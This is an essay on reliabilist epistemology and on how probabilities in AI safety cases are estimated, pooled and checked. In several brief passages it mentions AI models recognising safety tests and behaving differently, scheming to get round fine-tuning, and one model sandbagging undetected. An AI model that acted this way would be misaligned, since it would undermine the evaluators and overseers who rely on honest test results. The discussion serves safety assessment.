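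A reliable process can produce false beliefs, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman gave no exact threshold for how often a process must produce true beliefs to count as reliable, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague too.

The believer doesn't have to know her process is reliable. A woman with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a dog outside even if she has never had her eyes tested. This gives reliabilists a short answer to sceptics who demand proof that the senses can be trusted, but Laurence BonJour raised a well-known counterexample. Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right, although he has never checked them and has no evidence that anyone has such a power. A hunch convinces him that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was irrational even though the process was reliable. Goldman replied that Norman does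 have evidence against it, because someone with such a power would by now have noticed his hunches coming true. Beddor finds the reply plausible, but it relies on the idea of evidence, and Goldman had hoped to explain justification without using any such idea.

### Reliable reasoning from fallible premises

Good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion, so it is unfair to judge a way of reasoning by how often its conclusions are true. Goldman instead asked whether it is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. On his account, a conclusion is justified if conditionally reliable reasoning produced it from justified beliefs.

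Joining two beliefs with "and" is perfectly reliable in this sense, since the conjunction must be true if both beliefs are. But suppose the two beliefs come from independent sources that are each right 90 per cent of the time, and that a process must be right at least 85 per cent of the time to justify a belief. Each belief is then justified, and because the step that joins them never goes wrong, the conjunction is justified too by Goldman's rule for reasoning. Yet the whole process, from the two sources to the conjunction, is right only 81 per cent of the time (90 per cent of 90 per cent), which is below the threshold. A reliabilist has to decide whether justification depends on the reliability of each step or of the whole process.

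Conditional reliability also does little to justify a conclusion by itself. In one of Beddor's examples, Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese, along with several other absurdities, and infers that they are all true. His reasoning is perfectly reliable in Goldman's sense, but his conclusion is absurd because his premises are.

### Ten guests, a lottery and a preface

The problem arises even without assuming reliabilism. Martin Smith's *Risky Belief* describes a host who has invited ten people to a party. All ten are trustworthy and have accepted, so the host is justified in believing of each guest that he or she will come. If each guest independently has a 90 per cent chance of coming, the probability that all ten come is about 35 per cent.

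Many philosophers find it natural that justification is *closed under conjunction*, meaning that anyone who justifiably believes several things is justified in believing that they are all true. In the party case, closure would justify the host in believing something that is 65 per cent likely to be false. According to the risk aggregation argument, nobody can be justified in believing what is more likely false than true, so closure fails.

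Two older paradoxes raise the same problem for closure. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose. If that probability justifies believing that a ticket will lose, closure also justifies believing that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the lottery can always be made bigger. Comesaña notes in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?* that every theory that connects belief with degrees of belief has to deal with this paradox.

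In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), a writer believes every claim in her carefully researched book, but also believes that some claim is wrong, because most long books contain a mistake. If the book makes 500 independent claims, each 99.5 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 8 per cent. Closure would let her conclude both that every claim in the book is true and that some claim is false. Smith thinks this contradiction adds little to the case against closure, because the low probability that every claim is true is already a problem for closure, and it is easier to dispute whether she is justified in believing that the book contains an error.

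### Smith's defence of closure

Smith asks how the host could follow the advice to believe that each guest will come but not that all of them will. Someone who has checked the front door and then the back door believes that both are locked. He doesn't remember inferring this, and it seems wrong to say that he needed to. Similarly, a man who called somebody a liar and then a cheat could not defend himself by saying that he never asserted the two together.

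Following the advice would also take a lot of work, because any group of seven or more guests has a less than 50 per cent chance of all coming, and there are 176 such groups. The host could avoid this by doubting some of the guests, but he would have to doubt four, who are as reliable as the other six. The argument only requires him not to believe that all the guests will come, so he would be going further than it requires if he believed that some won't. He could hardly believe that a particular group of seven won't all come, since the chance that they will is 48 per cent.

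Smith sees only one other way to save closure, which is to say that evidence justifies a belief only if it makes the belief certain. He thinks this invites scepticism, because hardly any belief would then be justified. He therefore accepts that the host is justified in believing that all ten will come, even though that belief is probably false. He calls this the most alarming consequence of his view.

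Smith's argument is stronger if belief is all or nothing than if it comes in degrees. Smith doubts that any behaviour could show that the host believes each guest will come without believing that all ten will. But a host could sensibly set ten places, accept an even bet that any one guest will come, and refuse an even bet that all ten will. Smith could answer that the refusal shows only low confidence, and that belief is a different state from confidence. That answer would preserve closure, but a host deciding whether to pay in advance for a dinner that is wasted unless all ten come would still need the 35 per cent probability that they will.

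### Accepting a long argument claim by claim

An argument might need 40 independent claims to be true, and a reviewer might accept each with 98 per cent confidence. The chance that all of them are true is then about 45 per cent. Yet if closure holds, accepting each claim commits her to all of them together and to whatever follows from them, so she can reject the conclusion only by rejecting at least one claim.

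If closure fails, a reviewer can accept every claim in a safety case and still not accept its conclusion. If the author asks which claim she disputes, she can say that she disputes none in particular but expects at least one to be wrong. This answer frustrates authors because they can't address it by repairing one claim. They could instead strengthen the evidence for many claims, or rebuild the argument so that it needs fewer.

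Both sides accept the 45 per cent figure but disagree about what the reviewer commits herself to when she approves each claim, so they would interpret a list of accepted claims differently. If she also reports a probability for the whole argument, readers can use it without choosing between the two views.

### Why a check is more than another premise

The 45 per cent is the probability that several claims are all true. The conclusion of an argument is usually a single claim, which can be true even if a claim used to reach it is false. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, argues that treating the two alike makes error appear to grow faster than it does. It also leads to a paradox. Consulting an expert or rechecking a proof adds a fallible step, so if every such step adds error, these precautions must make a conclusion less secure.

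Roush first shows why we can't label the steps of an argument "reliable" or "justified" and then drop the numbers behind those labels. Suppose a driver counts a mechanic as reliable if he is right at least 80 per cent of the time. She has good grounds for thinking that one mechanic is right 81 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, so she is justified in thinking both are reliable. One tells her that her car needs a new battery, and the other tells her that it doesn't. If being justified in thinking a source reliable were enough to justify believing what it reports, she would be justified in believing both that the car needs a new battery and that it doesn't.

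Now suppose that she consults one mechanic, who recommends a new battery. She is 80 per cent sure that he is right 90 per cent of the time. Let $R$ be the statement that he has that reliability and $p$ the statement that she needs a battery. If she is wrong about him, Roush assumes that the chance of $p$ is even. By the law of total probability,

$$P(p) = P(p \mid R)\,P(R) + P(p \mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.82.$$

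Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, the probability that the driver is right about the mechanic and also needs a battery. But she only wants to know whether she needs a battery, and she may need one even if she has misjudged him. She uses her belief about the mechanic to reach her conclusion, but that belief isn't part of the conclusion. Roush calls this relation composition.

The result depends on the 0.5, which corresponds to the chance that a system is safe even if an assumption about it is false. If the driver knows that the mechanic's reliability is between 85 and 95 per cent even if it isn't exactly 90, her confidence in $p$ is between 89 and 91 per cent, which is higher than her confidence in her judgement of him. If he might be inventing faults to sell batteries, and only 20 per cent of his recommendations would be right if he were, her confidence in $p$ is 76 per cent.

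### When does an extra step reduce error?

Roush gives the example of a painting that reaches an auction through fifteen people, each with a 99 per cent chance of passing on the genuine work. The genuine work has about an 86 per cent chance of arriving. Composition gives almost the same result as multiplication here, because somebody who has received a fake can't pass on the original.

The buyer therefore hires an expert, who examines the painting and declares it genuine. With invented figures, suppose that the buyer is 90 per cent sure that her opinion on such a painting is right 97 per cent of the time, and that he would otherwise put it at 60 per cent. If he counts her as one more link in the chain, he gets $0.86 \times 0.9 \times 0.97$, about 75 per cent. But if he bases his belief on her opinion alone, Roush's rule gives

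$$0.97 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.933.$$

The extra check raises his confidence from 86 to 93 per cent. It helps because the expert looks at the painting itself, so a lorry driver's mistake months earlier doesn't make her opinion wrong. When players whisper a message along a line, an extra player can't help in this way, because he hears only the last whisper.

Filling a gap in a proof also replaces one large step with smaller, more reliable ones. If a reader gets the large step right 90 per cent of the time, and each of three smaller steps right 99 per cent of the time, they will get all three right at least 97 per cent of the time. Roush allows that smaller steps can be less reliable for some people, such as an expert who is good at large steps but makes slips when bored by small ones.

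A step added to the end of an argument replaces nothing, and it can still preserve the argument's reliability. If line $C$ has probability $c$, and the new line $D$ has probability $a$ when $C$ is true, then $D$ is at least as probable as $C$ when

$$P(D \mid \neg C) \ge \frac{(1-a)\,c}{1-c}.$$

If $C$ has a probability $c$ of 0.88, and $D$ has a probability $a$ of 0.95 when $C$ is true, then $D$ is at least as likely as $C$ only if it is at least 37 per cent likely when $C$ is false. With $c$ at 0.96 and $a$ unchanged, $D$ would be less likely than $C$ even if it were certain when $C$ is false. A strong argument is therefore harder to extend without losing confidence than a weak one.

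Roush uses a worked example to reach a different conclusion. She finds that $D$ must be 57 per cent likely without $C$ in one case, and 86 per cent likely in a second case where $C$ has less support of its own. But for each argument to stay as reliable as it was, her inputs give 64 and 48 per cent, so the requirement falls between the two cases instead of rising. Both figures are above 37 because her formula leaves out the cases in which the first premise is false. She is still right that an argument loses less reliability as it gets longer if its later lines are plausible on other grounds.

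Checking an argument twice helps if a second clean result is more likely for a sound step than for a faulty one. A second check adds little if it follows the same routine and misses the same mistakes, so Roush recommends checking the steps in reverse order or asking somebody else. Her formal conditions imply that the second check never flags a sound step as faulty. This is stricter than necessary, because a check that occasionally does so can still help.

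### Reliable over which cases?

The figures for the mechanic and the expert count correct answers over some set of cases, and the choice of set can change them a great deal. Suppose that a safety test gives true verdicts on 95 per cent of the AI models that don't recognise it as a test and on 40 per cent of those that do, and that 20 per cent of models recognise it. Over all models its reliability is

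$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.84.$$

A developer who quotes 95 per cent has picked the favourable reference class. That would be fair only if somebody had shown that the model didn't recognise the test.

A narrower class is often the right one, as it was for the weather forecaster on a day with a front approaching, so an assessor who learns that the model did recognise the test should use the 40 per cent figure. But she can't keep narrowing indefinitely, because if she counts only tests of this model, by this team, on this day, she is left with a single case. The method's reliability in that class is 100 per cent if the verdict was true and zero if it was false. Any true verdict would then count as perfectly reliable, and calling it reliable would mean only that it was true.

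Narrowing the class of cases also leaves less data, so the estimate becomes imprecise long before only one case is left. If the 40 per cent came from 4 true verdicts on 10 models, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent.

Philosophers call this the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used to argue against reliabilism in 1998. In an example that Beddor adapts from them, a woman looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday and comes to believe there is a maple tree near her house. She formed this belief by perception, by vision, by vision in good light, by vision on a Tuesday, and by looking at a maple while wearing clean shoes. All these descriptions are true, but the processes they describe differ in reliability, so process reliabilism doesn't settle whether her belief is justified until someone specifies which process matters.

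The conditions in which the process operates need the same attention. Beddor describes Renée, whose every experience is an illusion produced by a demon. Perception is wholly unreliable in her world, but most people feel she is as justified as anyone else in trusting her eyes. Some reliabilists reply that we should measure reliability in conditions that are normal for perception, while others measure it in the world of whoever is judging Renée. Both approaches imply that she is justified, but their defenders must answer the charge that they chose them to get that result.

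### Replies to the generality problem

One reply relies on common sense. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of 16 questions, more than half the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up experiment, some people rated how reliable each process was and others rated how justified each belief was, and the two sets of ratings correlated strongly. These results suggest that people share a way of sorting processes, but they don't show that it is the best way when a decision depends on the answer. Most people would probably describe the safety test simply as "testing", which hides the difference between 95 and 40 per cent.

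Jack Lyons instead draws on cognitive science, identifying a process by the algorithm the mind is running and the variables that systematically affect how it runs. These include lighting and attention, but not the day of the week. By analogy, recognition of the test would count as such a variable, and 84 per cent would be an average over two different processes. Kelly Becker's related proposal uses the narrowest process that causally produced the belief, provided that its description doesn't mention what the belief is about. This condition rules out narrowing the process down to "forming this particular true belief".

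Comesaña borrows from evidentialism. The relevant type of method is always *believing this claim on the basis of this evidence*, and it is reliable if the claim is probable given the evidence. This helps answer a case Jonathan Adler raised against reliabilism. One in 1,000 of a factory's widgets is defective. A lazy inspector stamps every widget "OK" without looking and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A careful inspector uses a detector that errs 3 times in 1,000, so she is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Her beliefs seem better justified, although his method is more reliable.

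Sorting the beliefs by their evidence resolves much of the puzzle. Suppose the detector errs equally often on good and defective widgets. Out of a million widgets, it reads "OK" for 996,003 good ones and 3 defective ones. When the careful inspector believes a widget is good because of an "OK" reading, she is wrong about 3 times in a million, while the lazy inspector's belief that a widget is good is wrong once in 1,000. She is less accurate overall because about three quarters of the "defective" readings are false alarms.

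Comesaña later gave an example that counts against part of this approach. A trainee doctor sees symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he hasn't learned of the connection. The disease is certain given the symptoms, yet his evidence doesn't seem to support the diagnosis. Comesaña now uses an evidential probability that he doesn't define by how often beliefs are true. Beddor observes that this gives up on explaining justification by reliability alone. *Complexly Based Beliefs* raises a different doubt.

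Many important beliefs rest on many grounds at once. The paper argues that no type of process gives the right answer for beliefs like these, so no solution to the generality problem can succeed.

An assessor can judge a method's reliability without fully solving the reference class problem. She should use the narrowest class that reflects what she knows about the case and still contains enough cases to estimate how often the method succeeds, and she should state which class she chose.

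### Reliable degrees of belief

Process reliabilism usually concerns beliefs that a person either has or lacks, but Frank Ramsey had already applied the idea to degrees of belief in the 1920s. *Reliabilism and Defeat* recounts his proposal that the best degree of confidence in a certain kind of memory depends on how often such memories are correct.

Richard Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* compares two modern versions of the view that justification depends on reliability, using "credence" for a degree of belief. In its example, Aafira and Halim are both 90 per cent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that nine in ten days like today are followed by sunny ones, while Halim is hoping for good weather for his garden party. Jeff Dunn counts a process as reliable if it is well calibrated, so that 90 per cent of the claims to which it assigns a credence of 90 per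 cent are true. Weng Hong Tang requires a credence to match the objective probability of the claim given the ground for that credence.

Both accounts need a further condition. Suppose an urn holds 50 white and 50 black balls, all numbered. Someone draws number 73 and sees that it is white, but uses only the number to assign a credence of 0.5 to its being white. Half of the balls are white, so this credence is perfectly calibrated, but it ignores what the person has seen. Tang therefore adds that the person must not have a fuller ground that gives a different probability, which is close to the requirement of total evidence. Pettigrew shows that with this addition, and with Comesaña's way of choosing the process, exactly the same credences are justified on both accounts.

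Pettigrew objects that neither account explains why matching a frequency should be valuable. He starts from accuracy, meaning high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods, and counts a credence as justified if it has the highest expected accuracy given the person's fullest ground. He arrives at the same credences again. The approach also gives a threshold for plain belief. If a true belief is worth $R$, a false one costs $W$ and suspending judgement is worth nothing, believing beats suspending when the probability exceeds

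$$\frac{W}{R+W}.$$

If believing a falsehood is nine times as bad as believing a truth is good, a claim must be at least 90 per cent likely to be worth believing. Two independent claims at 91 per cent each meet that threshold, but their conjunction, at 83 per cent, doesn't. Closure therefore fails on this account, because a conclusion can follow from claims that are each worth believing without being worth believing itself.

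### Combining reliabilism with Bayesian confidence

Bayesian rules require a person's credences to fit together and to change in the right way with new evidence, but they put few limits on her starting credences. Somebody who begins certain that the moon is made of green cheese can obey every rule and stay certain. Reliabilists can criticise that starting point. But according to Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, the reliabilist accounts of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew allow a person to break the Bayesian rules and still have fully justified credences.

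Beddor combines the two by scoring credences for accuracy. One common score is 1 minus the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reliability of a credence is its average score over all relevantly similar situations. If it rains in half of them, a credence of 0.9 in rain averages 0.59, 0.2 averages 0.66, and 0.5 averages 0.75, the highest possible. In general, the most reliable credence equals the share of situations in which the claim is true.

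Now suppose the person can look out of the window, and that appearances are right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is raining. If she sets her credence in rain to 0.9 when it looks wet and 0.1 when it looks dry, her average score rises to 0.91. Beddor proves more generally that Bayesian updating is the most reliable method available to someone whose starting credences are as reliable as possible, provided that she learns only truths and knows what she has learned. But if her starting credences are badly wrong, Bayesian updating can be very unreliable.

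The synthesis helps with cases where someone has evidence that a reliable process has gone wrong. Suppose a museum visitor with good eyesight sees a blue sculpture. A curator tells him, mistakenly, that it is a white sculpture under blue lights, and he ignores her. His belief came from good vision in normal light, so simple process reliabilism still counts it as justified, which seems wrong. In Beddor's account, the visitor would have given "blue" a low credence on the supposition that a curator said this, but he did not lower his credence to that level when she did.

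Choosing the reference class remains a problem. Beddor leaves open whether the relevantly similar situations are the ones close to the actual situation or the ones normal for the believer. If the class contained only this afternoon, and it rained this afternoon, the most reliable credence in rain would be 1, even for someone who had not looked out of the window.

### Can a method vouch for itself?

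In 2000, Jonathan Vogel raised a problem for reliabilism now known as bootstrapping. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it. On Monday she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these she concludes that the gauge was right on Monday. She does the same every day through Friday, and on Saturday she infers from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight and the gauge are reliable, and her reasoning appears to be too. Yet she has learned nothing about whether the gauge works, because she never compared it with anything else.

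Some invented figures show the size of the error. Roxanne starts out 60 per cent confident that the gauge works, and a broken gauge would be right half the time. If she treats the week as five observed successes, her confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5^5} \approx 0.98.$$

But she observed only the five readings. If a broken gauge was just as likely as a working one to produce them, her confidence should still be 60 per cent.

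Jonathan Weisberg proposed a special rule against this kind of feedback, in which conclusions drawn from some evidence are reused as further evidence. Beddor derives the rule from Bayesian updating. Roxanne's confidence on Saturday that the gauge is reliable should equal the confidence she had on Sunday that it would be reliable if it gave those readings. The beliefs about the tank that she inferred from the readings can't add any further support.

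This explains what is wrong with her reasoning, but the reliabilist part of the synthesis raises a further question about her starting credence. If the gauge works in every relevantly similar situation, the most reliable starting credence in its reliability is 1, so Roxanne would meet the reliabilist ideal by being certain of the gauge before ever looking at it. Updating stops her from gaining confidence through circular reasoning, but it doesn't show whether her initial confidence was justified.

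### An objection from induction

Stewart (2026), in *Conditional reliability and induction*, uses Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction to question whether conditional reliability can account for ordinary reasoning from past to future. An emerald is "grue" if somebody examines it before tomorrow and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the green emeralds, one can infer that an emerald first examined next week will be green. By the same pattern of reasoning, one can infer that it will be grue, and therefore blue. Both inferences have true premises, but their conclusions conflict.

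One can invent any number of predicates like "grue". If inferences that use them count as instances of the same process as ordinary induction, most instances lead from true premises to false conclusions, so the process is conditionally unreliable. Stewart argues that, on the standard analysis, no inductive inference could then justify a belief, and proposes a new analysis that considers which inferences a reasoner is disposed to make.

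In Beddor's synthesis, the starting credences rule out the prediction that unexamined emeralds are grue. Someone who starts out expecting them to be grue will be inaccurate in nearly all situations like the actual one, so that starting credence isn't justified. This gives the right answer about emeralds, but only because emeralds stay green in the situations that count as similar.

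## Where do the probabilities come from, and should a safety case state them?

Most of the probabilities in a safety case for frontier AI come from somebody's judgement, because there is no long record of similar systems from which to estimate them. Some engineers conclude that the numbers are worthless, while others reply that leaving them out only makes the judgement vaguer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a disaster in support of each view. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, decision-makers heard that the plan had a "fair chance" and understood different things by it. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about how its seals behaved in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

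Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a bad opinion of these methods and one had a good opinion.

### Asking a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues nevertheless looked for usable probabilities in the cyber inability argument. They expanded the branch supporting the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so this branch relies on detecting new attacks after release and taking the model offline before they do much harm. It also relies on an inference that an AI-enabled attack would cost less than $1 billion in its first seven days, because no earlier novel attack had cost more. The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the argument is strong.

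Some claims in such a case only restate a test record, and an assessor can give them a probability of 1. The difficult claims are forecasts. For instance, someone has to judge whether executives would take a profitable model offline within a day of learning that its safety case had failed.

For questions like this, forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates, a measure of spread, fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the simulated experts whose answers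 changed least between rounds.

They first tried the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the humans could sometimes draw on more than six months of news from after that point. Its forecasts were also less extreme. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, a forecaster who said "40 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated.

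The panel then estimated how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would turn out to be true:

| Defeater | Estimated probability | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
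| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Evaluators can't see all enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

The last column shows how repeatable the estimates are but not how accurate, because a panel that made the same mistake every time would have a spread of zero. Seven of the estimates lie within 11 points of one another, so a single run of the panel could easily rank them in a different order. Only the estimate for scheming clearly differs from the rest. The model's knowledge stopped in October 2023, long before researchers measured evaluation awareness in frontier models or saw Astra sandbag undetected when told to, so the estimate of 19 per cent may now be too low.

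All 50 experts are also the same model. Telling a copy to be an economist doesn't give it an economist's evidence, and the differences between copies come partly from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Barrett and colleagues set it high to get varied views, reporting that the answers were too similar at zero and useless at 2. The copies' disagreements may therefore reflect only chance, not the differences in knowledge that can divide human experts. Disagreement could still be a useful warning. The panel tended to be more divided on the Metaculus questions it got wrong, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

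If the estimates were accurate, the cyber case would fail. The most probable of the eight defeaters has a 27 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that all eight are false can't be higher than that. If the defeaters were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the case would remove or weaken most of the defeaters.

### Which doubts should a team investigate first?

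A safety team has limited time, so Barrett and colleagues also propose an order for investigating defeaters. The team starts with any that challenge the logic of a step, followed by any that would force wide changes to the system or the argument. It ranks the rest by a score,

$$\frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the defeater is true, $I$ is the rise in confidence in the top claim if the team refutes it, $E$ is the effort of finding out, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each $w$ is a weight that the team chooses.

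Their example uses invented inputs, not the panel's estimates. One defeater is that past attacks went undetected for weeks, with $P=0.75$, $I=0.08$ and $E=0.6$. Another is that staff under commercial pressure would ignore the shutdown protocol, with $P=0.65$, $I=0.03$ and $E=0.8$. With all weights set to 1, the scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the team should look into undetected attacks first.

Adding $P$ and $I$ can rank defeaters badly. A defeater with $P=0.9$, $I=0$ and $E=0.6$ would score 1.5 and go to the top of the list, even though checking it would teach the team nothing that mattered to the top claim. An assessor's expected confidence after a check must equal her confidence before it, so if refuting the defeater wouldn't raise her confidence, confirming it can't lower it. Multiplying $I$ by the chance of refuting the defeater, $1-P$, and dividing by effort would avoid this problem.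 The product $I(1-P)$ is the expected rise in confidence, which equals the expected fall. In the published example, this score gives the same order as the original one.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are hard to justify, but that the work of producing them can improve a safety case. They didn't test this by comparing a case before and after the exercise, but their example makes it plausible. Asking what would happen if staff ignored the shutdown protocol led them to suggest an independent authority to oversee shutdown decisions, which is useful whether the right probability is 65 or 30 per cent. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier advice to use such figures to compare arguments, and not to rely on the absolute probability of the top-level claim.

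### Averaging the opinions of several assessors

When assessors disagree, somebody has to decide how to combine their probabilities. Statisticians call this opinion pooling. The simplest method is the arithmetic average, which turns 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.7. Geometric pooling averages on a multiplicative scale. For $k$ assessors with equal weight, it takes the geometric mean of their odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/k}.$$

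The odds for 0.9 and 0.5 are 9 and 1. Their geometric mean is 3, which gives a pooled probability of 0.75. Extreme opinions have more influence here than in an arithmetic average. If one assessor gives a claim a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, unless another assessor gives it a probability of one, in which case the formula is undefined.

Geometric pooling has the advantage that, if assessors agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, they get the same answer whether they pool their opinions before or after updating on it. Suppose two assessors give a claim probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and both accept that a test result has a likelihood ratio of 3 in the claim's favour. Geometric pooling gives 0.9 in either order. Arithmetic averaging gives 0.857 if they update first and 0.875 if they average first.

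The order also matters when a conclusion needs several premises. Two experts assess two premises, and each expert regards the premises as independent:

| | First premise | Second premise | Both premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

Multiplying each expert's probabilities first and then averaging the products gives 0.53, the figure in the corner. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each premise first and then multiplying gives $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Both calculations are correct, but the order of averaging and multiplying changes the result.

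The gap arises because the average can be read as an even chance that each expert is the one to trust. If the first premise is true, the probability that the optimist is the one to trust rises from 0.5 to $0.45/0.70$, or about 0.64. This raises the probability of the second premise from 0.7 to about 0.757, so the probability that both premises are true is $0.7 \times 0.757$, or 0.53. The premises are independent for each expert but not for someone who is unsure which expert to trust, and multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 leaves out that dependence.

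Averaging first can also give the higher figure. If one expert gave 0.9 and 0.5 and the other gave 0.5 and 0.9, averaging first would still give 0.49, but averaging last would give 0.45. The gap between the two methods also grows with the length of the argument. If there were ten premises, and one expert gave each of them 0.9 while the other gave each 0.5, averaging first would give 0.028 and averaging last would give 0.175.

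Geometric pooling has the same problem. Pooling the experts' probabilities for each premise and then multiplying gives $0.75^2$, or 0.56, while pooling their probabilities for the conjunction gives 0.54. The two results agree only if the experts pool their probabilities for all four combinations of true and false premises.

An assessor should therefore pool the experts' probabilities at the top claim when every expert has a view of the whole argument. This keeps each expert's figures together and lets a reader see that the experts separately reached 0.81 and 0.25. That disagreement may matter more to a decision than the average of 0.53. Barrett and colleagues instead propose averaging their panel's opinions on each claim and passing the averages up the argument, which loses track of which experts were optimistic throughout. They could fix this by running the whole calculation once for each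 expert before averaging.

Pooling experts' probabilities for the top-level claim works badly when the experts know about different things. A security engineer may have good grounds for an estimate about the sandbox but none for one about what novices can do. It makes more sense to pool estimates for each premise only from people qualified to judge it, and then to ask separately how the premises depend on one another.

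Neither kind of average is right if the experts have different evidence that they haven't shared. Suppose two assessors both start at 50 per cent and each reach 80 per cent from separate, conditionally independent evidence. Any average of their opinions is 80 per cent, but somebody with both sets of evidence should be 94 per cent confident. Experts should therefore exchange their reasons before anybody averages their numbers. The need for this exchange is the best argument for a Delphi panel of people who know different things.

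### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Good inputs don't help if the calculation that combines them is unsound. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve proposed methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Only two came with any empirical assessment. Proposers usually supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer.

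Graydon and Holloway reproduced those examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods, though Bloomfield and Rushby write that Graydon and Holloway found them for all twelve. In one counterexample, a very weak subclaim at 5 per cent is hidden among nineteen strong ones at 99 per cent, and lowers the average only to 94 per cent.

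Another is the belief network by Zhao and colleagues. When confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety falls only from 89.996 to 86.404 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would have rejected both arguments as unsound before anyone calculated a probability. They also blame the belief network's result on a generic template, and think engineers should build each network for the specific argument.

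This answers the extreme examples, but it depends on reviewers knowing when a claim is probable enough to count as true. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 gives no threshold for that. If reviewers accepted any claim that was at least 90 per cent probable, twenty independent subclaims at 90 per cent would all pass, though the chance that all of them are true is only 12 per cent. Reviewers also judge probabilities in the soundness review, even if nobody writes them down.

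The reply also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. They asked for controlled experiments or historical studies to show whether a method's results deserve trust. Bloomfield and Rushby offer better-reasoned formulas and more worked examples, but they don't compare calculated confidence with what later happened to real systems. The two sides disagree less about practice. Graydon and Holloway object to using unvalidated figures to decide whether a critical system should enter service, and Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend their figures only to supplement logical review and the search for defeaters.

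### Belief without a single probability

Dempster-Shafer theory, which half of the twelve methods draw on in some form, lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. She might assign 0.6 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.3 to "either". Her *belief* in safety is then 0.6, and its *plausibility*, one minus her belief in "unsafe", is 0.9. The difference, 0.3, measures how much she doesn't know.

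Problems arise when she combines sources. Dempster's original rule multiplies the sources' figures, discards every combination in which they contradict each other, and scales up what is left. Suppose one investigator is 99 per cent sure that the monitor caused an accident and gives the sandbox 1 per cent. Another is equally sure that the scoring software caused it and also gives the sandbox 1 per cent. The sandbox is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and the methods in the review don't all use the same one.

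Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of competing rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. These methods also assess soundness and strength together, so a large amount of favourable evidence can hide a serious objection. Bloomfield and Rushby would have reviewers resolve such objections first. This is a good reason to reject the combination rules for the upper levels of an argument, but a weaker reason to give up probability intervals. An assessor can get an interval without Dempster's rule by calculating the lowest and highest probabilities that her assumptions allow.

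### Searching for defeaters and recording what is left

Most alternatives to a single number concern how people review a case. Barrett and colleagues describe a search for defeaters in three rounds. First, the team that wrote the case attacks it, for example by supposing that it has failed and asking what the most likely reason is. Then colleagues who did not help write it attack it, and finally outsiders do. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

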